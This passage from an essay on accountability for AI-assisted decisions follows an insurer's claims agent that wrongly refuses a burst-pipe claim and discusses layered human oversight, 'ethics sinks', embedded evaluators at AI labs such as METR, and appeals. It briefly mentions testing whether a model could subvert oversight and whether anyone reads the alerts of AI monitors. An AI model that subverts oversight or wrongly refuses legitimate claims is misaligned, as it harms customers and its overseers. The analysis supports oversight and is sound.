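Gaube and colleagues recommend at least three layers of human oversight, because a manager who reads one refusal at a time may never notice a pattern, and an audit of last month's refusals comes too late for a customer who needed the money then. In *real-time* oversight, someone corrects or stops a single output before it does harm. In *systemic* oversight, someone reviews many outputs over days or weeks, which may lead to retraining the AI system or reorganising the work around it. In *compliance* oversight, someone enforces the law and the organisation's contracts. Their example is a hospital compliance officer who uses patients' reports to require developers to retrain a model.

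At the insurer, a manager would review some refusals before they go out. A team of analysts would study all the refusals and might notice that refusals of claims for slow leaks had doubled since the insurer began using the claims agent. A compliance officer would read complaints and have the authority to order a change. Gaube and colleagues stress that an organisation has to assign each of these tasks explicitly.

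It should also say how much it expects from each layer. According to Gaube and colleagues, the least demanding form of effective oversight is for people to take over when the AI system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Catching the system's errors while it appears to be working normally is harder. The most ambitious aim is for people and AI together to do better than either would alone, which requires people to leave good outputs alone as well as correct bad ones. A director is unlikely to get this from a manager who has 96 seconds per case.

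Layers of oversight fail when they share a source of information. If the analysts study only the claims that the checker flagged, and the compliance officer reads only a monthly summary of those flags, the insurer effectively has one layer of oversight instead of three, and none of the three would find the burst pipe claim. At least one layer needs information that does not pass through the checker, such as complaints, repair bills or a random sample of refusals.

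### Ethics sinks

Organisations could lose track of who was responsible for decisions long before they had AI. In the kind of bureaucracy the sociologist Max Weber described, officials give up much of their freedom to follow their own convictions, and in return they take little blame for decisions that follow the rules. This can be fair in a democracy, because responsibility passes up the hierarchy to politicians whom voters can remove.

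The bargain fails if responsibility passes to something that cannot hold it. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call the result an "ethics sink", a responsibility gap that people fail to notice because they have mistaken something for a moral agent. For example, an official says that the system approved a decision, everyone treats the system like a colleague, and nobody asks who decided to rely on it. Unlike agency laundering, this can happen without anyone trying to avoid responsibility.

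Schmitz and Bryson blame ethics sinks on design decisions, such as buying software that keeps no proper records or letting a department use a system without saying who answers for it. They deny that AI makes ethics sinks inevitable, and they hope to make any design that allows one look plainly negligent. If they succeed, being unable to tell who made a decision would count as evidence against whoever set up the arrangement, rather than as an excuse.

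They propose three requirements for public bodies:

- Every decision that involves AI needs a clear and fair line of human accountability.
- People must be able to verify that the system's outputs are correct and appropriate.
- A public body should introduce AI only where it does not weaken either the faithful carrying out of the law or the long-term stability of the state.

The word "fair" in the first requirement excludes scapegoats. The people who are ultimately answerable must have real discretion over what happens as well as something to lose. Someone in a moral crumple zone lacks that discretion.

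Schmitz and Bryson do not think the second requirement means that officials have to understand the calculations inside a model. If software marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both and see whether it marked the right points. They argue that checks like this will always be possible in a bureaucracy as long as people can read the laws that go in and the decisions that come out.

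This seems too optimistic. The policy and the letter refusing the burst pipe claim were both readable, but a reader needed the plumber's report and some knowledge of plumbing to see that the refusal was wrong. Checking outputs also takes time, which is usually what the organisation hoped to save. The requirement is still useful if it prevents an organisation from automating more decisions than it can verify.

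Schmitz and Bryson's third requirement addresses the loss of variety in officials' moral outlooks, which error rates would not reveal. They draw on research suggesting that this variety makes public services more stable. One official notices the hardship a rule causes, another questions an unlawful instruction, and a third goes to the press. If an agency replaces hundreds of officials with one AI system, the few people who configure it make choices that those officials used to make separately. The agency might then apply the law more consistently, but fewer people within it would be able to object when the law or the government goes badly wrong.

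The framework has no enforcement mechanism. It can guide a public body that wants clear lines of responsibility, but a body that finds an ethics sink convenient will ignore the framework unless a court, an auditor or a legislature insists on compliance.

### Evaluators inside the company

Developers of the most advanced AI models have largely chosen for themselves how much of their internal work outsiders can see. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes how outside groups have tested early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they tested whether the model could subvert oversight. But testing a model before release reveals little about how well the company monitors the models it uses internally.

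Evaluators have since gained more access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let the nonprofit examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to its own staff's, along with company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

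Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant to them, because some of the information would help malicious actors or competitors. Independent evaluators are therefore meant to study this information and publish conclusions that the public can rely on.

How far the public can rely on independent evaluators depends on the terms they work under. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic could have vetoed METR's earlier review of its risk report but cannot veto what the six evaluators publish. It can still require them to remove certain sensitive information.

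The two assessments of Anthropic that METR published on 5 November show both the value and the limits of these terms. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it also says those models may already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold, a disagreement METR was free to make public.

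The other is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the removed information could help other developers move faster. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but must trust METR's judgment of it.

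In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) would have liked fewer redactions in Anthropic's report but accepts them in exchange for getting the report at all. He supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version, which would give the redacted information to a body that can demand answers while keeping it from competitors.

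Other critics think the arrangement itself is unsound. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

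METR depends on AI companies more for access than for money. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It can test a published model without the developer's involvement, as it has done with several models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But it needs a company's permission to go in and find out whether anyone reads the alerts from an AI monitor.

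In *The Incoherence of Reflexive AI Governance*, Sawaf (2026) goes further than Gyges and argues that a company cannot govern itself at all, just as a football team that supplies the referee for its own match is not really refereeing it. Sawaf thinks AI governance has this defect throughout, because companies run the internal safeguards and outside regulators rely on what the companies choose to report. He proposes a separate layer, outside the company's control, that judges what an AI system does as it runs and lets others inspect its judgments.

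The referee comparison is right about authority, but it makes internal checks sound less useful than they are. A team that studies recordings of its own fouls may well commit fewer, even though it still needs a referee. Embedded evaluators are in between, since they can contradict the company in public but cannot give it orders. Sawaf's layer would also need people to run it. If the layer were itself an AI overseer, the body in charge would have to answer for what the overseer missed.

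A legislature could remove much of evaluators' dependence on developers without creating a new institution. It could require developers to give evaluators access, let a public body choose the evaluators for a fixed term, and give that body the unredacted report. Developers could still ask to keep trade secrets out of the published version, but someone else would decide. Access alone would not guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, according to EconoTimes.

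### The right to appeal

The customer watched the pipe burst in a kitchen that neither the evaluators nor the insurer's staff have seen. The customer therefore knows something that the claims agent, the checker and the claims manager all got wrong or never considered. An appeal brings that knowledge into the decision if it goes to a person who looks at the facts again and can change the outcome. If the insurer sends the appeal back through the same checker, the customer will probably get the same answer.

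An appeal inside the company may not be enough, because the reviewer works for the company that made the mistake. In the UK, customers can take a complaint about an insurer to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free if they are unhappy with the insurer's response or have waited eight weeks without one. The ombudsman's final decision binds the insurer if the customer accepts it. The ombudsman can ask questions, pass judgment and impose a consequence, which makes it a forum in Bovens's sense.

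Baum and colleagues note that, besides offering a justification or an excuse, the insurer might argue that the harm was not of a kind it had to guard against, or that its agent did not cause it. If it can give none of these replies, it should acknowledge the wrong or apologise. But Baum and colleagues add that a right to an answer does little for the people affected unless an institution recognises it and they have the means to use it.

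Most people don't appeal. The health research organisation KFF found that people with insurance from the US government's online marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims in 2023. Insurers reversed 44% of the decisions that customers appealed. People with stronger cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may be lower. Even so, an insurer cannot treat a lack of appeals as proof that its refusals are sound. If the claims agent wrongly refused a hundred customers and only one in a hundred appealed, the insurer would hear about a single case. The customer who is ill in a damp house may be among the least able to appeal.

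Appeals also depend on people knowing that a decision has been made about them. A customer receives a letter when the insurer refuses a claim, but may never find out that a fraud checker has marked them as suspicious and slowed down every later claim. A right to appeal can't help with decisions like these until the company tells people about them.

The insurer can make better use of the few appeals it receives. When the customer with the burst pipe wins an appeal, the insurer could search for every other refusal in which the claims agent wrote "slow leak" and the checker accepted it without reading the plumber's report. An assessor could then reopen those claims without waiting for anyone else to complain.
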